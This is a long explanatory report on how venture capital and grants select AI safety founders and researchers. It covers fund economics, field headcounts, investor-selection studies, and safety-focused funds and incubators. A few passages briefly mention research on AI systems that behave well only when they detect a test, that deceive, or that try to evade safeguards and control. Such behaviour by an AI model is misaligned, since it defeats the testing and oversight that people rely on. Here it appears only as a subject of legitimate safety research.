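# How venture funding selects AI safety founders and researchers

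## Venture funding and grants as ways to pay for AI safety work

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, examine their inner workings and look for ways to make them pursue the aims their developers intend, which is called alignment. Others work on policy, law and advocacy. Donors paid for much of this work in its early years, alongside universities and AI labs. In the 2020s some safety organisations also began to raise money by selling shares to venture capital investors.

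The source of funding affects who does AI safety research. Donors and investors look for different things in the people they fund, and the founders they choose then hire the rest of the staff.

### How a venture fund makes its money

Venture capital is money that professionally managed funds invest in young companies in exchange for equity, a share of the company's ownership. The fund managers raise most of this money from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments. Founders also hold equity, and startups often promise some to employees as stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set in advance. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so holders usually wait for an exit, which is either the sale of the whole company to a larger one or its listing on a stock exchange.

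Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation*, review research on the American venture capital industry. A fund typically lasts ten years. A few deals generate most of the returns, and many of the rest fail.

A $100 million fund that aims to return $300 million might buy 15% or 20% of each company at the start, but its stake shrinks as later investors receive new shares. If it holds 10% of each company at exit, it needs exits worth $3 billion in total to reach its target.

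If the fund backed thirty companies and all did equally well, each would have to sell for $100 million. In practice the results are very uneven. If twenty companies return nothing and eight sell for $50 million each, those eight bring the fund $40 million. The last two must bring in the remaining $260 million, so each has to sell for $1.3 billion, and the managers' fees push that figure higher. Because nobody knows at the outset which two they will be, the managers have to ask whether each of the thirty could become a billion-dollar company.

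The same reasoning gives a rough rule for a single investment. The fund puts about $3.3 million into each company and needs $10 million back on average. If a company has a probability *p* of an exit at value *V*, and is otherwise worthless, the fund can expect 0.1 × *p* × *V*, so *p* × *V* must be at least $100 million. A company with a 5% chance of success must therefore be worth at least $2 billion if it succeeds. For a dependable small business with a 90% chance of reaching $20 million, *p* × *V* is only $18 million, so the fund should turn it down.

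Lerner and Nanda argue that because a venture fund has to sell its investments within ten years, managers favour ideas whose prospects become clear quickly. Software suits them because a team can build a product cheaply and see whether anyone wants it. By one index they cite, software deals between 1991 and 2019 returned 24% a year before fees, against 2% for clean technology. They worry that promising firms in renewable energy and advanced materials may go unfunded even where they would benefit society broadly. Early investors also depend on larger funds to pay for a company's later growth, so they have a reason to avoid companies those funds would refuse. None of this evidence concerns AI safety, but a venture fund has the same structure whatever it invests in.

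### What a grant buys

A donor who makes a grant pays for an expected benefit to other people and gets no ownership stake or financial return, even if the work succeeds. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI models under control, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

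Suppose five theorists do conceptual alignment research at a cost of $1 million a year. They study what alignment requires and why it might fail, mainly through argument and mathematics. Their work yields no product, and they publish their results for anyone to use. If a donor thinks a year of this work has a 1% chance of producing something worth $1 billion to the world, the expected benefit is $10 million, ten times the cost. A donor who trusts those guesses should fund the work.

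A venture fund looking at the same group uses the formula above. *V* is the price somebody would pay to own the group, which is close to zero because the group has nothing to sell. The fund's expected receipt is therefore also close to zero, whatever the chance of a breakthrough. Raising the donor's estimate from $1 billion to $100 billion would not change this, because the benefit goes to people who never pay the group anything. In an essay for the funding platform Manifund that mostly favours for-profit structures, Carol makes the general point that companies earn money only for goods they can withhold from people who do not pay, and only from users who can afford them.

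The theorists cannot raise venture funding mainly because they have no route to a large exit. Their lack of sales is a smaller obstacle. Safe Superintelligence, the company of the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion in two years with some 50 employees, and its whole public output was a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). Its investors were presumably paying for a small or unknown chance of owning an enormously valuable AI system. Five people who offer only a better understanding of alignment cannot offer investors that chance.

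Grants have their own drawbacks. Carol says that fundraising rounds are three to twelve months apart and that a few overworked grantmakers must guess what would be useful, whereas a company hears from its customers within days. A nonprofit can charge fees (Manifund takes 5% of the donations it handles) but cannot sell equity, so it usually grows more slowly. Its tax advantage lets a donor who would otherwise pay 37% tax on the money give 59% more than they could after tax. Carol thinks growth outweighs this because an extra 10% chance of becoming ten times larger raises an organisation's expected size by 90%. That argument suits a company that sells testing software, but it is weaker for the theorists, who may not need fifty staff.

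A grantmaker at Longview, another philanthropic funder, replied that the essay gave too little space to the downsides of for-profit structures. The grantmaker added that, with far more donated money on the way, the near future might be the easiest time yet to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that a shortage of money was holding grantmakers back, and suspected that they feared funding harmful or poor projects. If Carol is right, more donations would help the theorists less than the amount of money would suggest.

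Much of that pool comes from equity. Anthropic listed its shares in autumn 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted leaned towards 10% or more. A fall on that scale would hurt safety startups and the donors who pay for theory at the same time.

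### Employers and the size of the field

Most startups are ordinary corporations, but Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Such companies can still sell equity. Carol expects this form to shield a company somewhat from investors but sees little in law that would make directors put the purpose first. The legal scholar Gad Weiss adds in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary American corporations already have wide freedom to favour safety, provided they can plausibly defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run. Investors who control the money or computing power a startup needs can put pressure on directors under either form.

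A firmer safeguard is to cap what investors can earn, as OpenAI once did. Weiss argues that such unusual structures may drive away capital and talent, and the returns from the thirty companies show why. If the fund could earn at most $50 million from any one company, its two big successes would bring in $100 million. With the $40 million from the smaller sales, the fund would end with $140 million instead of $300 million.

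*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the fullest public count of people working in the field, estimates that there are about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists the technical organisations individually but does not group them by funding source. The approximate totals below come from grouping the active ones that way.

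| Employer | Main source of money | Example | Technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Investors and sales of AI models | Anthropic | 90 |
| Smaller company | Investors and customers | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | 75 |
| Nonprofit | Grants, donations and some fees | Redwood Research | 260 |
| University group | University budgets and research grants | Center for Human-Compatible AI | 130 |
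| Government institute | Taxes | UK AI Security Institute | 50 |

On these figures, companies of all sizes employ a little over a quarter of technical safety staff, and the smaller ones employ about an eighth. Some organisations are hard to classify, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and began as a nonprofit before spinning off a company. Counting its 19 people as company staff would raise the companies' share to about 30%. Far fewer people do conceptual work. The active groups listed under "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them, had eight people in total. With the four people at the Alignment Research Center, which the list classes as theoretical, the total is twelve, or 2% of the technical field. That figure excludes theorists at larger organisations.

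These numbers are all rough estimates, since the analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff from their websites. The list has 10 technical safety staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there said it had about 18 and that many academics do safety work without using the label. Chinese groups were largely missing. On the non-technical side, the list has 25 people at one Cambridge centre, but a member thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. The proportions between employers are probably more reliable than the totals, though errors this large could shift them too.

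No equally detailed count exists for 2026. If the number of technical staff kept growing at the 21% a year that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* calculates, there would be about 730. In spring 2026, MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, paid a contractor to map the whole field, covering the headcount and spending of every organisation the contractor could find. In its *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. According to the notes, counting is hard because the same funder's name turned up at four different organisations and some charities spend only part of their budget on AI.

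Other figures from 2026 measure different things. In March, the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. LinkedIn reported that AI safety vacancies rose 91% in a year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), but LinkedIn's definition includes compliance and child-protection jobs that the 2025 count would leave out.

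### Three types of researcher

MATS also has names for the types of people that safety teams need. A Connector creates new research agendas, often by linking an abstract argument to something researchers can test. For example, a Connector might reason that a model could behave well only when it detects a test, then design the first experiment to check. An Iterator runs experiments within an existing agenda, for instance by repeating that check on twenty models and refining it each time. An Amplifier manages or scales a team, such as a research manager who hires ten more people for the project and keeps it on schedule.

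MATS Research has since interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they lack. The types describe what people do, not who pays them. Many conceptual researchers are Connectors, but a Connector can just as well start a company around a new experimental method.

### How funding could change who does the work

Venture funding could alter the mix of people in AI safety through three processes. The first is self-selection, in which people decide whether to apply. The second is selection by investors and employers, who choose among the applicants. Investors in young companies rely heavily on signs of the founders' quality. The third is an incentive effect, in which people change what they work on after they have the money.

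The three can produce the same result. In a group of 200 researchers, for example, 40 might do conceptual work and 160 run experiments. Ten companies get funded, and a year later one of the ten founders does conceptual work, although conceptual researchers made up a fifth of the original group.

- Self-selection: 10 conceptual researchers and 90 experimenters applied, and investors funded one in ten of each.
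- Selection by investors: half of each group applied, 20 and 80, and investors funded 1 of the 20 and 9 of the 80.
- Incentive effect: investors funded 2 conceptual researchers and 8 experimenters, and one of the two then dropped theory to build a product.

A list of the ten founders isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. We would also need records of who applied, who was refused, and what the founders worked on before and after they were funded. The explanations also call for different remedies. If theorists never apply to funds, a new fund that welcomes them would achieve little. A recruitment drive would also do little if investors turn down every theorist who applies.

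Real cases are harder to classify than hypothetical ones. Ought was a nonprofit that did alignment research aimed at scaling up good reasoning. In September 2023 it sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new public benefit corporation that makes a research tool, and most of its staff joined the new company. Elicit raised $22 million in early 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* presents this as a for-profit built on donor-funded research and raises the question of how the donors feel. Chen, a friend of Elicit's founders, replied that Ought had spent about $10 million in total and recovered about $8 million by selling its Elicit shares. Chen also recalled that the team had changed direction several times while donors were still funding it, before the product caught on. If so, much of the move from research to product came before the 2025 investment,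 and at most the prospect of such funding could have encouraged it.

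## How venture investors choose founding teams

The best research on how venture investors choose companies covers startups in general, most of them American, so we have to infer how it applies to AI safety. Economists have asked investors what they look for, tested them in an experiment, and compared their early judgements with how the companies turned out. Investors give great weight to the founding team, but they also need a business that could grow very large.

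### From first contact to investment

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 investors at 681 venture firms in late 2015 and early 2016 for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016). The average firm screened about 200 companies a year and invested in four, according to Gornall's summary of the published article.

The 2016 draft describes the stages in between, though it reports about 100 companies for each investment instead of 50. Of those 100, investors meet the managers of about 25 and bring about eight companies to a meeting of the firm's partners. About four reach due diligence, in which investors call references, study the industry and compare the company with its rivals. The firm then makes a formal offer to one or two and completes one investment, since some companies accept a competing offer. The average deal takes 83 days and 118 hours of due diligence, though early-stage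 investors move faster.

Three-quarters of the companies a venture firm considers drop out before anyone at the firm has met the people running them. An introduction helps at this stage. Only about 10% of deals start with a company's managers approaching the firm. More than 30% come through investors' professional networks, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies the firm already owns shares in. Investors find almost 30% themselves.

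*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the internal records of a small Chicago fund that considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021. The fund closely analysed 13.5% of the deals referred by other investors, compared with 5.3% of those that arrived by email or through its own contacts and 2.7% of those its staff found at conferences and startup programmes. Companies referred by other investors were also more likely to raise money later, so the fund may have had good reason to favour them. Even so, a researcher with a good idea who knows no investors has a harder start.

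### What investors say they look for

Gompers and colleagues asked venture firms to rank the factors behind their choices. 47% of firms ranked the team first, 37% ranked a feature of the business first (its business model, product, market or industry), and 14% ranked the company's fit with the fund first. Most firms considered several factors important, with 95% naming the team, 83% the business model, 74% the product and 68% the market.

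When the economists asked investors what makes a good team, more than two-thirds mentioned ability. Industry experience came second, and the other common answers were passion, entrepreneurial experience and teamwork. A scientist with no sales experience could do well on most of these criteria.

Early-stage and software investors were more likely than others to say they put the team first. Early-stage investors probably do so partly because a new company offers little else to judge. Among early-stage firms, 31% did not forecast a company's cash flows and 17% used no financial measure at all. Healthcare investors leaned towards the business, and they cared far more about industry experience than about passion.

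The economists recruited many of the survey's respondents through leading business schools, and they think the sample leans towards successful investors. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) found in *Human Capital in Venture Capital* that 5% of venture capitalists generate 90% of investment profits, so this bias may matter less than it seems. A bigger problem is that investors may not know why they choose as they do. Almost half said they often made gut decisions, and only one firm in ten analysed its past decisions quantitatively.

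### An experiment on what investors notice

Records of completed deals cannot settle the question either. Founders with impressive careers may also have better ideas, which the investor saw but an economist studying the deals did not. The records also omit the companies that investors turned down.

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, dealt with both problems by running an experiment on AngelList, a website that connects startups with angel investors (individuals who invest their own money). In the summer of 2013, they sent 16,981 emails about 21 real startups to 4,494 investors. Every email described the startup's idea and how much money it wanted. The emails could also include details of the founding team, the startup's traction (such as revenue or user growth) and its existing investors.

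AngelList normally showed each of these details only if it was impressive enough. The team qualified if its founders had studied at a university such as Stanford or MIT, or worked at a company such as Google. The researchers then hid some of the qualifying details at random. If 3,000 investors were due to hear about a startup with a strong team and good traction, 1,000 would see both details, 1,000 only the team and 1,000 only the traction.

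Since chance alone decided who saw which information, the three groups should have been alike in other ways, and all of them were looking at the same company. Unlike a survey, this design can therefore establish that the information caused any difference in interest between the groups that was too large to be luck.

Investors opened 8,189 of the emails and clicked through to the startup's profile from 16.5% of them. Showing details about the team raised the click rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. The estimates for traction and existing investors were 1.6 and 1.0 points, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The team and traction estimates are close, though, so the experiment is better evidence that the team matters than that traction doesn't.

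To see what they would have found without randomisation, Bernstein and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the emails that AngelList would have sent anyway, with every qualifying detail included. The apparent effect of the team rose to 4.6 points and that of traction to 3.7. More than half of this apparent team effect therefore came from something other than the team, probably because startups with strong teams also tended to have better ideas.

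A strong team could attract investors for two reasons. Talented people have other options, so their decision to join a startup suggests that its idea is good. They may also be better at carrying the idea out. Investors who specialised in the startup's industry responded to the team just as strongly as other investors did. If the team mattered only as a sign of a good idea, these specialists should have cared less about it, because they could judge the idea for themselves. Bernstein concluded that investors care about the founders' ability to execute, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

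A click is only a first step, though investors who clicked were more likely to ask for an introduction and somewhat more likely to invest. The more important limitation for AI safety is that every email described a business. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much an impressive team increased investors' interest in a company that AngelList already considered promising, not how investors would respond to an equally impressive team with nothing to sell.

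### Whether strong teams make successful companies

Investors have long argued over whether to bet on a company's managers (the "jockey") or its business (the "horse"). Arthur Rock, an early investor in Apple, thought a great team could find a good opportunity even if it had to move to a very different market. Don Valentine of the venture firm Sequoia looked first for a large market. He invested in Cisco, a networking company that many others had turned down because they thought its team was weak.

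In *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 venture-backed companies from an early business plan to their stock-market listing and, where they could, for about three years afterwards. Only one company changed its core business, but 28% had a different chief executive by the listing from the one in the business plan, and 56% did by the annual report about three years later. The economists also found that 7.5% of all non-financial startups that listed in 2004 had changed their line of business.

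They concluded that investors should put somewhat more weight on the business, since a company can replace a poor manager more easily than a poor idea. But all the companies they studied had gone public. If no startup ever changed its business, and half of the successful ones but all of the failures replaced their managers, a sample of successes would still show stable businesses and changing managers, even though good managers at the start improved a company's chances. The economists raise this possibility but think it unlikely.

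The median company was also nearly two years old when it wrote its plan, so the study could not detect earlier changes of direction. According to Chicago Booth's *Bet on the Horse*, Kaplan said the advice might not apply to "raw start-ups". Many AI safety companies are at that stage when they first seek money.

The Chicago fund's records cover failures as well as successes. Its staff scored 366 companies on their team, market, product and exit prospects, and invested in 114 of them. Jang and Kaplan then looked up how the companies fared. A high team score predicted that a company would raise at least $1 million in venture capital. After they allowed for industry, timing and deal source, the team score predicted neither survival nor raising $10 million or more. The product score predicted raising $10 million and $25 million, and the market score helped predict raising $50 million.

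Jang and Kaplan take this as a sign that investors give the team too much weight. They cite two other recent studies, of American and French investors, that reached the same view using machine learning. However, investors also decide whether a company raises its first $1 million. If most investors like impressive founders, a high team score will predict early funding whether or not such founders build better companies. The fund had also screened out most companies before it scored any, so the remaining teams may have been too similar for differences between them to show. The data also come from a single fund in the American Midwest, which invested mainly in ordinary software, consumer, health and finance startups.

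### How often founders lose control

Founders often stop running their companies before they go public. Kaplan and colleagues found that a founder was still chief executive at 49% of the venture-backed companies that went public in 2004, compared with 61% of those without venture backing. An earlier study by Baker and Gompers, cited by Gornall, found a share of about a third for venture-backed companies. Some of these founders presumably left by choice, so the figures do not show how many were pushed out.

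The practice may have become less common. Lerner and Nanda report that during the 2010s investors competed for the best deals by offering founders friendlier terms and supervising them less closely. They add that starting a company had become so cheap that early investments were sometimes too small to justify much supervision. Some well-known founders still lost their jobs, including Travis Kalanick at Uber.

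Investors can more easily back a scientist who has never run anything if they have the chance to bring in a new manager later. But if the founder started the company mainly to make AI safer, the new manager may care less about that aim, and the founder may no longer have the power to insist on it.

### Why few technologies suit venture funds

Fewer than 0.5% of American companies receive venture capital. Lerner and Nanda cite research finding that even among firms that filed for a patent, only 7% went on to raise venture capital. They argue that venture funds suit a narrow range of technologies, which has become narrower.

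Charles River Ventures, founded in 1970, is an example of venture capital's shift toward information technology. Its first 18 investments included birth control for dogs, strong fabrics for balloons and complete systems for pig farming. Fewer than half involved communications, information technology or human health care. By December 2019, about 90% of the companies it listed were in information technology.

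Venture funds favor software partly because early tests cost less. Suppose a fund has 20 software ideas, only one of which will work. If it tests each for $250,000 and then puts $5 million into the winner, it spends $10 million to get one success. If it instead has 20 ideas for new battery materials, and each needs $5 million before anyone can tell whether it will work, it spends $100 million to get one success, which has to be worth ten times as much. Lerner and Nanda use batteries as an example because a material that works in the laboratory may still cost too much to make at scale, and nobody can estimate demand without knowing the price.

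AI has made software tests cheaper still. Berge, an investor at the venture firm Antler, told Fortune (2026) that $100,000 may now achieve what once took a few million. Berge thinks the best founders keep changing their product in response to what works. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that American venture investors moved towards smaller and more frequent investments after the release of ChatGPT. Cheaper tests could help unknown founders, because a fund risks less on each of them, but they do little for work that can't be judged by a quick test.

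Development time also matters because a fund has a ten-year life. Drug companies are an exception and can attract venture capital even though they often need many years and large sums to produce anything. Lerner and Nanda explain that drug approval and payment rules let investors estimate what a new medicine would be worth if it passed its trials. Slow and uncertain science can therefore attract venture capital when investors can predict what buyers will pay for the result.

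The market must also be large, because a fund needs a few very large exits. Lerner and Nanda do not list market size as a separate cause.

Some AI safety work meets all these conditions. A small team could build a tool that checks customer-service chatbots for dangerous answers, offer it to ten companies and learn within weeks whether any would pay. But a theorist who studies whether an AI system could hide its goals during training might need five years to reach an answer, and an investor still wouldn't know whether anyone would pay for it.

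### Famous researchers as founders

Investors sometimes fund teams that have no product. The Chinese startup database IT Juzi (2026) reports in *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* that at least nine AI companies reached a value of $1 billion within six months of starting in 2026. Nearly all had no product or revenue, and IT Juzi argues that investors were paying for the founders' past achievements.

Lin Junyang, who had led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, registered a company in May 2026. By August it was worth about $2 billion, and two venture firms had invested $100 million each. Lin kept control of about 88% of the company, so these investors would find it hard to replace Lin. Another of the nine is AMI Labs, the company of Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. AMI Labs planned to spend its first year entirely on research.

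Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first large funding round in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). Jeff Dean, a long-time Google researcher, co-founded and runs the company, which aims to use AI to solve hard problems in machine learning, science and engineering.

IT Juzi chose these companies for their rapid rise to very high valuations, so an ordinary researcher's chances are far lower. Only one of the nine, a maker of robotic hands, was profitable, and IT Juzi warns that valuations could fall sharply if a technical bet fails. Still, the cases show that investors can regard a scientist with no sales record as a strong founder. The nine founders also included Kalanick, so the cases are not evidence that commercial experience has lost its appeal.

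Academics can also have commercial ideas. *Academic Entrepreneurs and Market Applications in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that AI startups with at least one academic founder had technologies with 13% more market opportunities than startups without one. That result covers only academics who had chosen to start a company, and they may be more commercially minded than their colleagues.

Like the backers of Safe Superintelligence, investors in these nine companies could still hope for an enormous market. IT Juzi sorts the companies into those that let customers tailor AI to their needs, those that bring AI into the physical world and those that bet on the next generation of AI models. If any of these approaches succeeds, a great many people and businesses might buy the resulting products.

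### How a group of theorists would score

If the five conceptual alignment theorists from the earlier comparison with grants applied to the Chicago fund, they would gain points in the team section of its scorecard for skill, passion and knowledge of their field, but lose some for having no business experience. A well-known name might make up for that.

The theorists would do much worse on the other scores. For the market score, the fund considered the market's size and growth and the strength of the competition, and the theorists have no market. For the product score, it considered the product's value to customers, how customers had responded and how well the company could protect the product from rivals. The theorists have no customers, and they publish their results, so rivals can use them. The exit score depended partly on whether another company might buy the startup, which is unlikely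 here.

They would probably not reach the scorecard. The fund recorded its main reason for rejecting each of about 7,200 companies that it had not analysed closely. In 40% of cases the reason was location, because the fund wanted companies in the Midwest. In about a fifth, it was a poor business model, too much competition, too small a market or an idea the staff found uninteresting. The team was the main reason in fewer than 1% of cases. Staff who have read only a short pitch can usually tell whether a company has anything to sell, but they may not know enough about the founders to object to them, so that figure understates how much the team matters.

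Suppose the same theorists proposed a product instead, such as software that warns a bank when its AI system starts behaving differently than it did in testing. Their team score would hardly change, but the fund could now assess a market, a product and a possible exit.

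## Safety-focused funds and incubators, and where they operate

Investors who worry about AI risk might back people an ordinary venture fund would reject. Several funds now look for companies that could make AI safer and earn money, and a few programmes help people start such companies or nonprofits. Most public information about these funds and programmes comes from their own descriptions and investor directories. Nobody appears to have tracked their applicants the way Jang and Kaplan tracked the companies that approached the Chicago fund, so it is easier to find out whom they want than whom they reject.

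### Four funds and their terms

Geoff Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund. He is a former president of Y Combinator, the best-known American accelerator (a programme that gives young companies money and a few months of intensive help). According to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, the fund invests $100,000 in each startup through a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity") with a $10 million cap. The investor pays now and receives shares when the company next sells some at a set price, and the cap limits the company valuation used to price the investor's shares. If new investors value the company at $20 million, the Safe AI Fund still pays as though it were worth $10 million, so it gets twice as many shares per dollar. Its $100,000 buys roughly 1% of the company.

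If later funding rounds shrink that stake to 0.5%, the Safe AI Fund needs an average of $300,000 back from each company to triple its money, like the fund in the earlier example. The chance of success times the value at exit must then be at least $60 million, so a company with a 5% chance has to be worth $1.2 billion if it succeeds. A safety-focused fund needs the same returns as any other fund, unless its backers will accept less.

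In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston explains that the fund backs for-profit companies, such as one that proves where an AI system's computing takes place and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. Ralston accepts that this excludes some work, and thinks that some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". For these, Ralston wants public investment and sustained alignment research.

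Juniper Ventures, in San Francisco, invests only in AI assurance, which covers testing, security, insurance and other ways to establish that people can rely on an AI system. It launched its first fund in 2024, according to DNV, a Norwegian certification company that has committed $2.5 million to the second. The second fund's first three investments were in Apollo Research, in a company that verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and in a lab that builds private AI systems for handling sensitive data. NFX Signal's *Investing Profile* of Juniper's co-founder Nick Fitz lists a range of $100,000 to $1.5 million per investment, usually $500,000.

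Lionheart Ventures, also in San Francisco, invests in AI and mental health technology, including psychedelic medicine. F4 Fund's *Lionheart Ventures* lists investments of $100,000 to $5 million and describes the firm as one that follows other investors instead of leading. The lead investor in a funding round normally negotiates the price and terms, so a startup that wants Lionheart's money will usually have to convince another investor first, who may not care about safety. Lionheart's first fund dates from 2019, and its investments include Anthropic and the meditation app Calm, according to Gilion's *Lionheart Ventures*.

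Halcyon began as a nonprofit and added a venture fund later. Its founder, Mike McCormick, left the venture firm GPV in 2022. He says in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* that unusual investments can be hard to get past a firm's investment committee, and that venture capital is a narrow tool for a global problem. Halcyon therefore makes grants, starts organisations and advises people on changing careers, as well as buying shares.

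At the time of the interview, Halcyon had started 16 organisations and helped them raise about $250 million. McCormick's more recent profile on Founder Lodge gives figures of more than 20 organisations and $300 million. The grants directory Granted AI lists at least 13 companies in Halcyon's venture fund. Halcyon's totals combine nonprofits with companies, so it is unclear how much of the money funded work that has no customers.

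### Accelerators and incubators

Seldon Lab runs an accelerator in San Francisco for companies that work on AI security and assurance. For its second batch, it offered five to ten teams up to $500,000 each, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. The teams also got three months of office space, weekly founder events and introductions to customers and investors. Six teams were due to present at the closing event on 16 April 2026, according to Seldon Lab. The first batch, in 2025, was by invitation only, according to Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety*.

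Seldon raised part of its budget by selling investors a SAFE in itself, so some of its backers may also earn a return. On Manifund, Seldon Labs reports that the companies in its first batch together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. A commenter asked how much of this would have happened anyway. Seldon's co-founder Esben Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is under 6% of the total. Kran also said Seldon had helped companies register as public benefit corporations and had blocked an investor who, in Kran's estimate, might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years.

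Kran added that Seldon influenced the companies' strategy less than it might have, because the founders held strong opinions. That suggests Seldon mostly helped people who were already determined to start a company.

An incubator starts earlier and helps people find a co-founder and an idea. Catalyze Impact did this in London for people who wanted to start a company or a nonprofit. In its call for applications, it offered mentors, a stipend on request and introductions to donors and investors. Applicants needed either a rough plan for a research organisation or a willingness to join someone who had one.

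Much less is known about two other programmes. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses on AI safety, runs an Incubator Week in San Francisco that the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists as a fellowship. Entrepreneur First, a London company that backs people before they have a startup, runs a defensive technology programme called def/acc. The programme's only visible connection to the organisations discussed here is TamperSec, a hardware security company that went through both def/acc and Catalyze. One company isn't enough to infer how def/acc chooses people.

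### Whom they ask for

Halcyon and Juniper both mentor fellows at MATS. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* and *Juniper Ventures* set out the funds' criteria for fellows. These criteria don't apply to the companies the funds invest in, but Juniper expects some of its best fellows to found or join assurance companies.

| Programme | Who should apply | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
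| Halcyon's MATS stream | People with strong technical skills, knowledge of the field, experience with a usable product and openness to changing direction | San Francisco Bay Area | MATS |
| Juniper's MATS stream | Successful experimental researchers, or people with a background in security or as a startup's founding engineer | Bay Area, preferably Berkeley | MATS |
| Lionheart | "Exceptional, ethical founders" | United States | Gilion |
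| Safe AI Fund | Startups that build tools for AI safety, security or responsible deployment | Anywhere | *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* |
| Seldon's second batch | Highly technical founders, especially from OpenAI or Anthropic, and preferably in teams | San Francisco, full time | Effective Altruism Opportunities Board |
| Catalyze, 2024/25 | Researchers, entrepreneurial generalists, and people with some of both skills | Online, then London | Catalyze Impact |

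Halcyon counts mathematics among the technical skills it values, so a theorist would meet that condition. A theorist would find it harder to show experience with a usable product. Halcyon doesn't expect fellows to arrive with a polished pitch, but it does expect them to build something and to use their first ideas as a starting point for exploring the market. Openness to changing direction helps there, because a team that learns in its second month that no bank wants its software should try something else. It suits theoretical research less well, because few people would pay for answers to a theorist's questions.

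For the stream's other projects, Halcyon wants generalists with at least five years' experience in recruiting or similar work. McCormick says Halcyon's nonprofit side looks for people who have founded big companies, run large teams or held very senior posts in government or universities.

Juniper values judgement and independence above prior experience, which could help someone young. But the researchers it names are empirical ones who want to take their work into the real world. Seldon prefers former lab employees, but it lists promising founders joining AI labs instead as one of the most likely ways for its programme to fail, so it is competing for people with employers that can offer far more than $500,000.

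In its original plan, Catalyze Impact asked researchers for a good academic or engineering record, a promising research proposal and an aptitude for managing research. It asked generalists for about two years of project management experience and, ideally, a record of starting organisations. Suppose a researcher scores 9 out of 10 for research and 2 for business, while a generalist scores 3 and 8. A fund that requires at least 6 on both would reject them, but Catalyze could admit both and hope they formed a team that scored 9 for research and 8 for business.

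Catalyze also required everyone to be altruistic and to care strongly about reducing the worst risks from AI. It reasoned that founders without that ambition might achieve little, or might speed up the development of more capable AI instead of making it safer. A panel of experts was to judge the research proposals on how promising they were, how clearly they could lead to impact and how well they could grow. The panel did not have to ask about customers, but the growth criterion could still count against a theorist who works best alone.

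### The Catalyze cohort of winter 2024/25

Catalyze proposed to bring up to 20 people together for three months at a cost of $635,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and was planning a reduced version. About 130 people had expressed interest by then. This is not a count of applicants, because people could express interest without applying and Catalyze was also seeking out founders itself.

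Participants worked together online in November and December to see who made good partners. They then decided whether to commit to a co-founder, and Catalyze Impact assessed which pairs should continue to London in January. In early 2025 Catalyze introduced the eleven organisations that had taken part.

| Organisation | Founders | Work | Legal form in early 2025 | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Francesca Gomez, Seb Ben M'Barek | Testing safeguards against AI systems that try to evade them | Probably nonprofit | London |
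| Unnamed startup | Jacques Thibodeau | Automating safety research | Public benefit corporation | Bay Area |
| TamperSec | Jonathan Happel | Tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | Company | Germany |
| Netholabs | Catalin Mitelut, Christian Larsen, Jamie Boyd | Brain recordings for building computer models of whole brains | Company | London |
| More Light | Jay Ready | Protecting whistleblowers at AI labs | Nonprofit | London and San Francisco |
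| Lyra Research | Ronak Mehta | Automating safety research | Probably nonprofit | San Francisco |
| Luthien | Jai Dhyani | Turning research on AI control into usable software | Nonprofit | Seattle |
| Live Theory | Sahil | New research methods for hard-to-define concepts such as deception | Nonprofit for the time being | London |
| Anchor Research | Diogo Cruz | Testing how AI agents behave over days or weeks | Probably nonprofit | United States |
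| Aintelope | Angie Normandale, Joel Pyykkö | Alignment methods inspired by biology | Nonprofit | Germany, with a remote team |
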